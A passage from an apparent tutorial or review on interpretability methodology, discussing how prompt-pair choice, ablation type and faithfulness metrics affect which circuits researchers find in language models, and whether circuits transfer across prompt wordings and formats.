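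Psychologists have used this logic since the 1860s. The physiologist Franciscus Donders compared how long people take to respond to any signal with how long they take when they must first choose between responses. He wanted to "interpose into the process of physiological time some new components of mental action", and he took the extra time as the duration of the added component. Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015) quote this passage in *Donders is dead* and point out that Donders himself had doubts. He compared the problem to entering a room from two different sides to do something there, and said one shouldn't expect to leave by a third door after the same interval in both cases.

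Early brain-imaging studies worked the same way. They added a process to a task, subtracted the brain activity of the simpler task, and assigned the remaining activity to the added process. Friston and Price later called this "our first misconception" in *Modules and brain mapping* (2011). The method relies on pure insertion, the assumption that one can add a process without changing the existing ones or bringing in others.

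Friston and colleagues had attacked that assumption in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996), using an experiment on naming objects. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that when people see no object, a region in the temporal lobe has an activity of 10 whether or not they retrieve a name. Subtraction gives 0, so the region seems to have nothing to do with retrieving names. But when people see an object, the region's activity is 14 if they don't retrieve its name and 20 if they do, so the same subtraction gives 6. The difference between the two differences, 6 − 0, is called an interaction, and the real experiment found one of this kind. Detecting an interaction requires a factorial design, which varies two things independently and tests all four combinations, because a single subtraction compares only two of them.

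Brain researchers still start with subtraction. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on measuring brain activity with light, recommends it as a first step and adds that several different control conditions give more confidence than one.

Another way to avoid pure insertion is to keep the same task and vary each stage separately. *Timing the Brain* describes how Dehaene did this with a task in which people judge whether a number is above or below five. Writing "three" instead of "3" slows reading, choosing a number close to five slows the comparison, and requiring the non-dominant hand slows the response. The stages are probably separate if these delays add up, and they interact if one delay depends on another.

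Circuit research has an advantage here because the two prompts can differ by one word while the model's weights stay the same. But the model's components still interact. When researchers ablate the Name Movers, the Backup Name Movers start copying names. Removing one process therefore starts another, which violates the assumption of pure insertion.

### Several circuits for "addition"

Consider the prompt "44 + 22 =". GPT-2 small is no use for this example, because it answers none of the additions in the MIB benchmark correctly, but Llama-3.1 8B gets 96% right. There are several ways to corrupt the prompt:

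| Change | Corrupted prompt | What cancels out | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operand | 31 + 22 = | The operator and the other operand | Reading the first number, and the result |
| The operator | 44 − 22 = | Both operands | Reading the operator, and the result |
| Both operands, same result | 31 + 35 = | The operator and the result | Reading the two numbers |

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) helps predict some of what each comparison would find. In Llama3-8B, one head in layer 16 attends to the first operand, one in layer 2 to the operator and one in layer 15 to the second operand. Each passes on information only about the token it attends to. If only the first operand changes, the operator head passes on the same information in both runs, so patching it should do almost nothing. If only the operator changes, patching the two operand heads should do almost nothing. A researcher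 could publish either circuit as "the addition circuit", though the two would include different heads for reading the problem.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) patches between prompts such as "347 + 231 =" and "261 + 512 =". These prompts suit its purpose of finding neurons that handle particular digits. But the plus sign is the same in both, so the comparison can't show how the model knows to add.

Stolfo and colleagues used the third kind of comparison in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023). They paired questions with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, and compared the effects with those for ordinary pairs. A component that represents the operands should matter for both kinds of pair, while one that represents the result should matter only when the result changes. Early layers at the operand tokens had large effects for both kinds. Stolfo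 and colleagues concluded that attention carries the operands to the end of the prompt, where MLP blocks compute the result.

The choice of numbers can introduce a confound. The answer to 44 − 22 is 22, which is also the second operand, so a head that only copies the second operand would seem to help with subtraction. The pair 47 + 22 and 47 − 22 avoids this.

A factorial design would go further by changing an operand once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The label "addition" is better justified for a head that matters only with the plus sign, since a head that matters equally in both cases supplies numbers to more than one kind of calculation. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* reports both kinds. The three heads above improve faithfulness for all four operators, while others help only with particular operators.

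### Ablation changes the question

The replacement value also determines what cancels out. Replacing a component's output with zero removes everything it contributes, while using an average or a value from another prompt (known as resampling) removes only what varies between prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show why this matters in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, partly with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling that edge changes nothing, so the edge looks unnecessary, but setting it to zero breaks the program. Earlier researchers had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when testing three search algorithms based on resampling. The algorithms seemed to make mistakes,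 but all three scored perfectly when compared with the resampling circuit.

For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to study how GPT-2 small comes to output a name at all, and mean ablation to study what determines which name it outputs. But zero ablation can put the model in a state that no real prompt produces. A pair of prompts that differ in whether a name is expected next, such as the one ending in "John wanted to", is probably a safer way to study why the model outputs a name at all.

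Miller and colleagues also re-scored the published IOI circuit. The original 87% came from replacing whole heads with averages at specific token positions. Replacing edges gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100%. Scores were lower with resampled activations than with averages, and lower when ablating at every position than at specific ones. The score also depended on whether they averaged the logit differences first or computed a percentage for each prompt and averaged those. For example, if the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the first method gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. The second gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

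On individual prompts, the circuit's score sometimes reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues found the spread concerning, because a circuit that matches the model only on average may not explain any particular answer. Wu and colleagues think it is largely harmless. In their experiments, the extreme scores came from prompts where the full model's own effect was close to zero, so dividing by it inflated a small error. This explains the outliers well, but not the gap between edges and heads, or between averages and resampling, which appears across the whole dataset.

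More recently, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness at least ranks circuits correctly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, they altered published circuits while keeping their size fixed, and compared the results in pairs. They called a circuit better if it gave the model's own answer more often on new prompts or, for the Greater-Than task, if it more often gave a valid answer. In Greater-Than, the model has to complete a range of years with a later year. On this task, faithfulness favoured the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation. Zero ablation isn't always the worst choice, though. When they compared the published IOI circuit with altered versions of it, faithfulness favoured the worse circuit in 33.9% of pairs under mean ablation and only 3.9% under zero ablation.

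These figures make resampling look somewhat better than it is, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit was better. Even so, resampling misranked 13–24% of pairs among circuits that four search methods had found in pretrained models. The average loss was small, at most two percentage points of performance. The error rate was similar across three metrics.

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion, in which the components inside the circuit receive altered inputs and so no longer compute what they normally would. This is another failure of pure insertion. To test the explanation, they took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, at least one restoration corrected the ranking. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so a close ranking had many chances to flip, but they counted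 a correction only if it also held on new prompts.

### How much the circuit itself varies

The same choices also affect which circuit a search finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. For Greater-Than in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, EAP-IG with averages as replacement values found a circuit of 28 edges. Replacing the averages with values from corrupted prompts gave 16 edges and an index of 0.571 relative to the first circuit, consistent with all 16 being among the 28. When they also took the median of each edge's scores across prompts instead of the sum, they got 10 edges, and an index of 0.086, or three edges shared with the first circuit. All three circuits disagreed with the model on about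 20% of prompts, so their performance gives no reason to prefer one.

The overlap was also low on IOI, but that result is harder to interpret. The circuits had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the model on more than two thirds of prompts, so they may have been too small to do the task.

The dataset affects which circuit the search finds, even when the method stays the same. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and ran the search on each. The circuits had an average index of 0.561, partly because an edge's importance varies across prompts. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP it was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds its own noise.

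Some of that noise is avoidable. EAP-IG weights all gradients equally along the path from one prompt to the other. Wu and colleagues instead weight each gradient by how far the activation moves on that part of the path. With this weighting, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as with EAP-IG, and often more. They tested one template at a time because some of the variation comes from mixing templates.

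### Choosing and reporting

The claim should determine the comparison. A researcher who wants to explain how GPT-2 small detects a repeated name should change the repetition and as little else as possible, then check the result with a second pair of prompts that changes the repetition in a different way. If the claim covers more than one task demand, it's better to vary the demands separately and in combination than to change them all at once. Resampling or averages suit claims about what varies between the prompts. If the claim includes something that all the prompts share, the researcher needs new prompts that vary it.

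The metric also has to fit the claim. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a model picks the larger of two numbers. Suppose the clean prompt contains 80 and 50, and the corrupted prompt contains 20 and 50. Patching from the clean run into the corrupted one might raise the score of 80 just because the patch carries the number 80. So the metric compares the scores of 20 and 50. The patched model answers 20, although 20 is the smaller number in its prompt, so the patch must carry information about which position holds the larger number.

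A reader can only judge the result if the paper gives:

- the prompt pairs, and which demands change between them
- what the researcher replaced (heads or edges, at which positions) and with what
- the metric, the order of averaging, and the spread across prompts in raw logit differences as well as percentages
- the overlap between circuits from resampled datasets
- the result under at least one other reasonable ablation.

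Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only after testing at least 100 resampled datasets and finding an average Jaccard index above 0.8 between the resulting circuits. When the corruption is noise, they also recommend varying its strength, because the circuit in GPT-2 small changed with the noise level.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want papers to go further and list the assumptions under which a change in the output would identify a mechanism, test at least one of them, and explain what follows if it fails. One such assumption is that patching doesn't activate a normally idle pathway, as it does with the Backup Name Movers. Lin and Liu checked ten prominent interpretability papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions, although six papers discussed some. They found no such section in a larger set of 30 either, but the coders saw only titles,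 abstracts and publication details for that set, so that count is weak evidence.

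## Testing the circuit on other wordings and formats

Resampling prompts from the same templates shows how much a circuit depends on the words in the slots, but not how much it depends on the rest of the sentence. Testing that requires variants of the task that keep the input-output rule but change the wording, length, order, domain or format. If a model has one circuit for indirect objects, a circuit found on one kind of sentence should still work on another.

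### Building the variants

Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks: seven of IOI, five of addition, 17 of entity binding, and three of sequence completion. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them. In sequence completion, the model continues a repeated list of names. The first four rows of the table show this kind of variation. The last row shows a change of answer format, which matters for models that grade text.

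| What changes | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
| Complexity | Two names | Three names, two of which belong to the givers |
| Domain | "Mary" and "John" | "Person X" and "Person Y" |
| Position | A question about the first of eight boxes | A question about the eighth |
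| Answer format | A rating from 1 to 5 | Yes or no |

Ideally, a variant differs from the original in only one respect, so that a failure has one possible cause, but this is hard to achieve. Replacing "Mary" with "Person Y" changes more than the vocabulary, because the prompt now ends in "Person", a word that has already occurred three times. Heads that look up what followed a word earlier in the text may now play a different role.

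A variant is also a fair test of a circuit only if the full model can do it. GPT-2 small gets about 99% of ordinary IOI prompts right but only 61% of those with three names, so a circuit might do badly on three names because the model does too. Rai and colleagues excluded model-task pairs with low accuracy, so they tested Llama-3.1 8B on all four tasks, Qwen2.5 7B on all but addition, and GPT-2 small only on IOI and sequence completion.

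It can also be unclear which rule a variant keeps, because several rules give the same answers on the original prompts. One IOI variant is passive: "When Mary and John went to the store, John was given a drink by". Rai and colleagues describe it as preserving who gives and who receives, but Mary is now the giver. She is still the right answer, so the variant keeps the rule "output the name that occurs once" and breaks the rule "output the recipient". Another variant adds a sentence in which Mary is talking on the phone. Mary is still the recipient, but both names now occur twice, so this variant keeps the recipient rule and breaks the other.

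The two variants together help to distinguish the rules. In Llama-3.1 8B, the circuit found on ordinary IOI prompts has a faithfulness of 0.90 on the passive prompts, slightly higher than the 0.88 of the circuit found on those prompts. On the prompts with the phone call, it scores 0.83, compared with 0.98 for the circuit found on those prompts. This suggests that the ordinary IOI circuit relies partly on repetition and doesn't simply find the recipient. But the phone call also makes the prompt longer, which could also explain some of the gap. Adding a sentence about John instead, as Wang and colleagues did, would fix that.

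### Testing every circuit on every variant

After creating the variants, the researcher finds a circuit on each and tests every circuit on every variant. Rai and colleagues found their circuits with EAP-IG, keeping the top 5% of edges. They used 600 prompts per variant to find the circuits and another 200 per variant to test them.

Let $f(C_i, D_j)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit found on variant $i$ when tested on the prompts of variant $j$. The shortfall is

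$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

The test compares the transferred circuit with the one found on the target variant itself. It scores both circuits on the same prompts, so a variant's difficulty alone does not make the transferred circuit score lower than the other one.

A small shortfall might be due to chance, so Rai and colleagues estimated how much scores vary using the bootstrap, which resamples the test prompts with repeats allowed. From a variant's 200 test prompts, they drew two sets of 200 and took the difference between the circuit's scores on the two sets, repeating this 2,000 times. The noise floor is the value that 95% of the differences stayed below. A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than the higher of the two variants' noise floors.

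For example, IOI circuits in Llama-3.1 8B transfer from three-name prompts to two-name prompts but not the other way. Every floor here is below 5 percentage points. On three-name prompts, the two-name circuit scores 0.57, which is 41 points below the three-name circuit's 0.98. On two-name prompts, the three-name circuit scores 0.98 and the two-name circuit scores 0.90, so there is no shortfall.

The median floor was 5.6 points, ranging from 1.3 for addition to 21.9 for entity binding. One pair of variants had to be dropped because its floor was about 122 points. The fully ablated model scored almost as high on that pair as the intact model, so the denominator of the faithfulness formula was close to zero.

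This floor accounts only for the choice of test prompts, but the choice of discovery prompts could also cause part of a shortfall. A stricter floor would come from finding a circuit on each half of one variant's prompts and comparing the two circuits' scores.

The rule also does not penalize scores that are too high. In Qwen2.5 7B, the entity-binding circuit found on eight-item lists scores 1.98 on two-item lists, while the circuit found on two-item lists scores 1.11 on them. This counts as a successful transfer, although the first circuit exaggerates the model's behaviour almost twofold. Comparing how far each score is from 1 would catch such cases.

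### How often circuits transferred

Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants across the three models:

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. But 101 of the 136 are entity-binding pairs, and nearly all of those vary either the length of the list or the position of the box being asked about. The totals therefore reflect lists more than language tasks in general. Circuits for sequence completion transferred every time, and the addition circuits never failed in both directions.

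The largest drops occur when the position asked about changes. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes scores between 0.68 and 0.89 on each of the first seven boxes, but 0.27 on the eighth. The circuit found on eighth-box questions scores 0.93 on them. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results give 0.80.) All three entity-binding pairs that failed both ways also involve the eighth box. The model might find this box differently because it is the last item on the list and comes right before the question.

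Pairs that fail in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms, because neither circuit explains the other's prompts. Three of the seven such pairs come from changing names to letters in IOI, which failed in all three models. Exact patching confirmed the result in GPT-2 small, where the circuit for names scored 0.62 on the letter prompts and the circuit for letters scored 0.65 on the name prompts, while each scored at least 0.90 on its own prompts. Some of the other pairs have shortfalls much closer to the floor. For questions about the fourth and eighth boxes in Qwen2.5 7B, one of the two shortfalls is 5.9 points and the floor is 5.3.

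The results also depend on the search method. Circuits from plain EAP often failed on the prompts they came from, with 17 of 59 scoring below 0.3. If a circuit doesn't explain the model's behavior on its own variant, we can't infer anything about the model from the circuit's failure on another variant.

### What one-way transfer can mean

Most pairs transferred in one direction only. Rai and colleagues give two possible explanations. First, the mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other. The result for two and three names fits this explanation, because a model that can pick out one of three names already has the mechanism to pick out one of two. Second, the variants may use different mechanisms that overlap enough for one variant's circuit to perform adequately on the other's prompts.

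Transfer might also be one-way because one of the circuits is poor. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit found on lists of three objects scores 0.44 on lists of eight, while the circuit found on lists of eight scores 1.55 on lists of three. The circuit for lists of three scores only 0.41 on its own prompts, so the search probably missed much of what the model does there. The asymmetry therefore may not mean that a complex mechanism includes a simpler one. Before interpreting a one-way transfer, it's worth checking whether both circuits work on their own variants and whether the asymmetry persists at other circuit sizes.

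When one mechanism includes the other, a researcher who looked only at two-name prompts would find a circuit that fits them well but miss components that the model needs for three names. Starting with three-name prompts gives a circuit that covers both, although it may include parts that the two-name prompts never use.

### One faithful circuit for two tasks

The obvious response to poor transfer is to mix all the variants in one dataset and find one circuit. Rai and colleagues show why this can mislead. They ran the search on an even mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts in Llama-3.1 8B:

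| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Even mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits are useless on each other's tasks, but the circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks is at least as faithful on each task as that task's own circuit. It is mostly a combination of the two. Of its edges, 28% occur in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

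Averaging explains how this can happen. Suppose an edge scores 0.8 on every addition prompt and 0 on every entity-binding prompt. Its average over the mixture is 0.4, still far above the average for most edges, so it stays in the circuit. The circuit can include many such edges, because 5% of the roughly one million edges in this model is about 50,000.

High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a model uses a single mechanism. Addition and entity binding are clearly different tasks, but someone who mixed 15 sentence templates under the name "IOI" could get the same kind of composite circuit without noticing. The mixture doesn't have to be balanced. When IOI prompts made up 40% of a mixture with sequence completion, the circuit found on the mixture in GPT-2 small was as faithful on IOI as the circuit found on IOI alone.

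With EAP-IG, the mixed circuits worked on both tasks in all ten combinations of task pair and model. With plain EAP, they did so in seven of nine. One exception was addition mixed with entity binding, where the circuit scored 0.71 on one task and 0.08 on the other.

### Sorting the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose sorting prompts into groups before looking for circuits. Their method scores every edge on each prompt separately and keeps the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the prompt's total score. It then compresses each prompt's set into 20 numbers and uses a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar sets. The usual search then finds one circuit per group.

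The algorithm had no task labels, but in all three models every group it formed contained prompts from only one task. It also did fairly well at separating the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer in both directions. All of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts ended up in groups dominated by one variant. In four of the seven pairs, different groups' circuits clearly covered different variants. Random groups showed a boundary between the variants in two of the seven.

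For the other 129 pairs, the groups weren't consistently more informative than random ones. When the method set the number of groups itself within a single task, it typically split two or three variants into about ten groups, so Rai and colleagues gave it the right number. A researcher who doesn't know how many mechanisms there are can't do that. The groups are also unlabeled, so someone has to read the prompts in each one and work out what they have in common, and there may be no simple answer. The method is probably most useful for suggesting which variants to test against each other.

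### Families of prompts

The evidence so far suggests that groups of similar wordings share a circuit. If every wording had its own, no one could describe a circuit for a task.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. Their method, ACC++, needs no corrupted prompt, so the choice of one can't explain differences between the circuits. It starts with the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head among them, it breaks the head's input into contributions from earlier components, then calculates the effect of removing the most influential ones, one at a time, until the head would no longer attend to the word in question. The removed contributions become edges of the circuit, and the method repeats the procedure further back in the model. The IOI circuits in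 GPT-2 small averaged 85 components and 154 edges.

The circuits formed clear clusters. In GPT-2 small, the clusters depended mainly on which name came first, while in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they depended mainly on smaller changes in wording. Rai and colleagues found a similar split in GPT-2 small, where most prompts with Mary first fell into one group and most with John first into another. In the two larger models, prompts with either name first fell into the same group.

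Franco and colleagues also found that the same head can receive different information in different clusters. Across four languages, their IOI circuits reused many components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. A list of shared heads can therefore make two circuits look more alike than they are. One limitation is that ACC++ selects contributions by their effect on where a head attends, not on the model's answer, although removing them often affected the answer too.

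Wu and colleagues found an even sharper division for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. They identified a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts drawn from many templates. The templates split into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

Wu and colleagues took the circuit from "The senators like to watch television shows and" and used it on "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form. With the transferred circuit, the wrong form was more probable by 0.22. This is a single pair chosen as an illustration, but it shows that a transferred circuit can hinder someone who wants to control a model.

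The two prompts also require the model to do different things. In "The teachers the parent", the verb has to agree with "parent", the last word, so the model already has the relevant noun at the position where it makes its prediction. In the sentence about senators, the model has to carry information forward from the start of the sentence. Many of the other templates differ in the same way. Part of the division may therefore come from grouping two different tasks under the name "agreement".

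Wu and colleagues also tested whether simpler models would merge their circuits for different templates. They used small code-writing models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, on tasks such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. As the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the average overlap between circuits from different templates rose only from 0.31 to 0.34. A comparable ordinary model had an overlap of 0.37. Overlap between different tasks also rose, so the sparser models might just reuse more of their parts across all tasks.

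Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because no one can test every possible template. That seems too pessimistic if templates fall into a small number of groups. Their agreement templates formed two groups, and a researcher can study two circuits. Researchers still can't be sure, though, that a new sentence will belong to a known group.

### Changing the answer format

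People often use language models to grade other models' answers, and the grades can depend on the format of the question. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3 12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

Feldhus and colleagues searched for circuits in five models on five grading tasks, then reworded the instructions and repeated the search. The new circuits overlapped with the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped with each other. Only renaming the prompt's field labels noticeably reduced the overlap.

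Changing the answer format made a bigger difference. For each task, they found one circuit for ratings from 1 to 5 and another for a choice between labels such as "Yes" and "No". They call the overlap the Latent Evaluator and the rest Task Formatters. On a grammar task in Gemma-3 12B, 3 of the 17 heads they analysed belonged to both circuits, 9 only to the rating circuit and 5 only to the label circuit.

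The overlap alone doesn't show that the shared components contain the judgement. To test whether they do, Feldhus and colleagues recorded the components' activations on a prompt where the model gave a high rating, then inserted those activations into a prompt where the model would have chosen a negative label. If the components carry the judgement in a form that works for both formats, the answer should flip to the positive label.

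Qwen2.5 7B flipped at least 99% of the time on four of the five tasks and 66% on the fifth. The other models were much less consistent. Gemma-3 27B flipped 97% of the time on sentence similarity but at most about 5% on the other tasks. Llama-3.1 8B flipped no more than a quarter of the time on any task.

Feldhus and colleagues argue that the judgement is the same in both formats and that the format-specific components sometimes fail to pass it on. They acknowledge that the failures could also occur because the shared components encode the judgement differently in each format. Other experiments, which changed the activations along a single direction, support their account. Still, the evidence for a format-independent judgement is strong for one model and mixed for the other four.

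### An agreement circuit that does transfer

The clearest example of a circuit that works across wordings also involves subject–verb agreement. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found the circuit in Pythia-1b using only prompts such as "The key to the cabinet". The circuit has one attention head and 18 neurons (single units within the MLP blocks). Ten neurons respond to plural subjects, the head carries the information to the end of the prompt, and the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb.

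Yao and colleagues measured how much the circuit matters in two ways:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{avg}}}{G} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $G$ is the model's preference for "is" over "are" after "The key to the cabinet", measured as a difference in log probability. $G_{\text{avg}}$ is the preference when averages replace the circuit's activations, and $G_{\text{swap}}$ is the preference when activations from "The keys to the cabinet" replace them. $G_{\text{other}}$ is the unmodified model's preference on that plural sentence, which is −3.48. The averages reduced the preference from 3.48 to 0.76, so necessity is 2.72 / 3.48, or 78%. The swap reduced it from 3.48 to −2.29, so sufficiency is 5.77 / 6.96, or 83%.

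They then tested the same circuit on other sentences:

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase after the subject (used to find the circuit) | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject, as in "the key that opens the cabinets" | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause with its own subject, as in "the key that the guards hold" | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
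| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked with new subjects and verbs, and activations from one template could control the answer in another. The circuit failed on templates with an added adverb. The evidence still supports a much broader claim than one about a single template, because it includes sentences not written for the experiment.

Differences between the models may explain why agreement has one general circuit in Pythia-1b but two nearly separate ones in GPT-2 small. Pythia-1b is larger, and Yao and colleagues found that its agreement circuit kept shrinking and moved to a different head long after the model had learned the task. They suggest that a diffuse early circuit gives way to a more specialized one. But they didn't test whether the early circuit transferred less well than the later one, so it's unclear whether shrinking made the circuit more general.

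The sentences differ too. Most of Yao and colleagues' sentences vary in wording but require the model to do the same thing, which is to remember whether an early subject is singular or plural until it reaches the verb several words later. The templates used with GPT-2 small vary in which noun matters and how far away it is. The circuit in Pythia-1b did slightly worse when the verb came right after the subject, which fits this explanation.

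The biggest difference may be in what the researchers tested. Faithfulness tests ablate everything outside the circuit, so to score well a circuit must include every component that a particular wording requires. Yao and colleagues changed only the circuit and left the rest of the model running. Components specific to one kind of sentence could therefore still function, even if no one had identified them. A small set of components that the model uses for every wording would do well on this test, even if the full circuits around it shared few edges.

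The two results are therefore compatible. A model could have one route for carrying the subject's number and several ways of finding the subject. The judge circuits may also have a shared core and different parts for each format. Running both tests on the same circuit in the same model would show whether this is right. If the 18 neurons and the head control agreement in every kind of sentence, but the faithful circuits around them differ, then "carries the subject's number to the verb" would be a better name for the shared part than "performs subject–verb agreement".

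## Deciding whether two circuits are two mechanisms

Circuits from two sets of prompts can share few edges, as they did for the two groups of agreement templates in GPT-2 small. The model may then be computing its answer in two ways, or it may be doing one computation that a search can return as several different subgraphs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which an input X is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit with only A gives the right output for both inputs, and so does a circuit with only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't help, but intervening on single components does. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0. Only the circuit with both components passes every test of this kind.

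A search that removes edges one at a time, such as ACDC, would drop whichever of two redundant components it tested first and keep the other. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC repeatedly on IOI with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. The circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

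### Copying common and rare words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different circuits mean different computations. They chose copying because the prompts can vary while the task stays the same. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model has to predict the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five words with other random ones.

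The prompts differ in how common their words are. Makou and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in the Pythia models' training data and formed four frequency bands, matched for word length, plus a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three separate sets of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The four larger models copy correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every band. The smallest does so only 30–67% of the time, so its results are harder to interpret.

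The table shows the average overlap between circuits (as a Jaccard index) and their average accuracy:

| Parameters | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
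| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different bands differ in structure, but they work almost as well on other bands as on their own. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization". Circuits from the same band overlap more than circuits from different bands, and the difference is statistically reliable in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words also have more edges. Structure alone could therefore suggest that the models handle rare words differently, but the difference in overlap is tiny compared with the variation between repeated searches. In the largest model, even two circuits from the same band have an overlap index of only 0.385.

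They then asked whether the edges that distinguish a band's circuit mainly help that band. They started from the universal core, the edges that the circuits for all five conditions share, and added the band-specific edges. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band itself and by 73.3 on the other conditions, or 97% as much. The figure was 81% in the smallest model and at least 93% in the rest. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 3 points.

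The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, but its results don't fit that definition. In every model, the gain from adding these edges equals the whole gap between the core and the complete circuit, yet the paper reports elsewhere that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. The test therefore seems to have added every edge in a band's circuit outside the core. It still shows that the circuits are nearly interchangeable, but it provides little evidence about the rarest edges.

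The universal core alone recovers 67% of the full circuit's accuracy in the 160-million-parameter model but only 14% in the largest. Makou and colleagues then kept every edge that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In all models above 70 million parameters, this larger core closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit. If several routes can carry the same information, each search may leave out a different one, and keeping only the edges found by every search loses them all. The shared edges also include most of the connections between the heads that other researchers have linked to copying.

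### What the tests could have missed

A study that finds no difference between two circuits has to show that its method could have detected one. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which a single token at the start of the prompt selects one of two rules. One rule requires the model to copy a word from the prompt, and the other requires it to ignore the prompt's earlier words and answer from a memorised table. Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying and ablating MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules used different components.

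The same procedure detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This is good evidence that the procedure can detect two cleanly separated mechanisms, but it doesn't show that the procedure would detect two that share many components, as mechanisms in a pretrained model seem more likely to do.

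The copying results are still compatible with a weak specialization. Circuits had an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own condition, which was significant in all five models. Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to resampling because it disappeared under zero ablation. That isn't very convincing, because in the three largest models the added edges had almost no effect on any condition under zero ablation. With averages as replacement values, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, but it varied too much to be significant.

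They estimate that their test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. This estimate is approximate because the comparisons share circuits and prompts. The circuits also don't distinguish between token positions, so the test could miss two mechanisms that use the same edge at different positions.

To compare representations, Makou and colleagues used an interchange intervention, patching the residual stream at the last position of one prompt into a prompt from another band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

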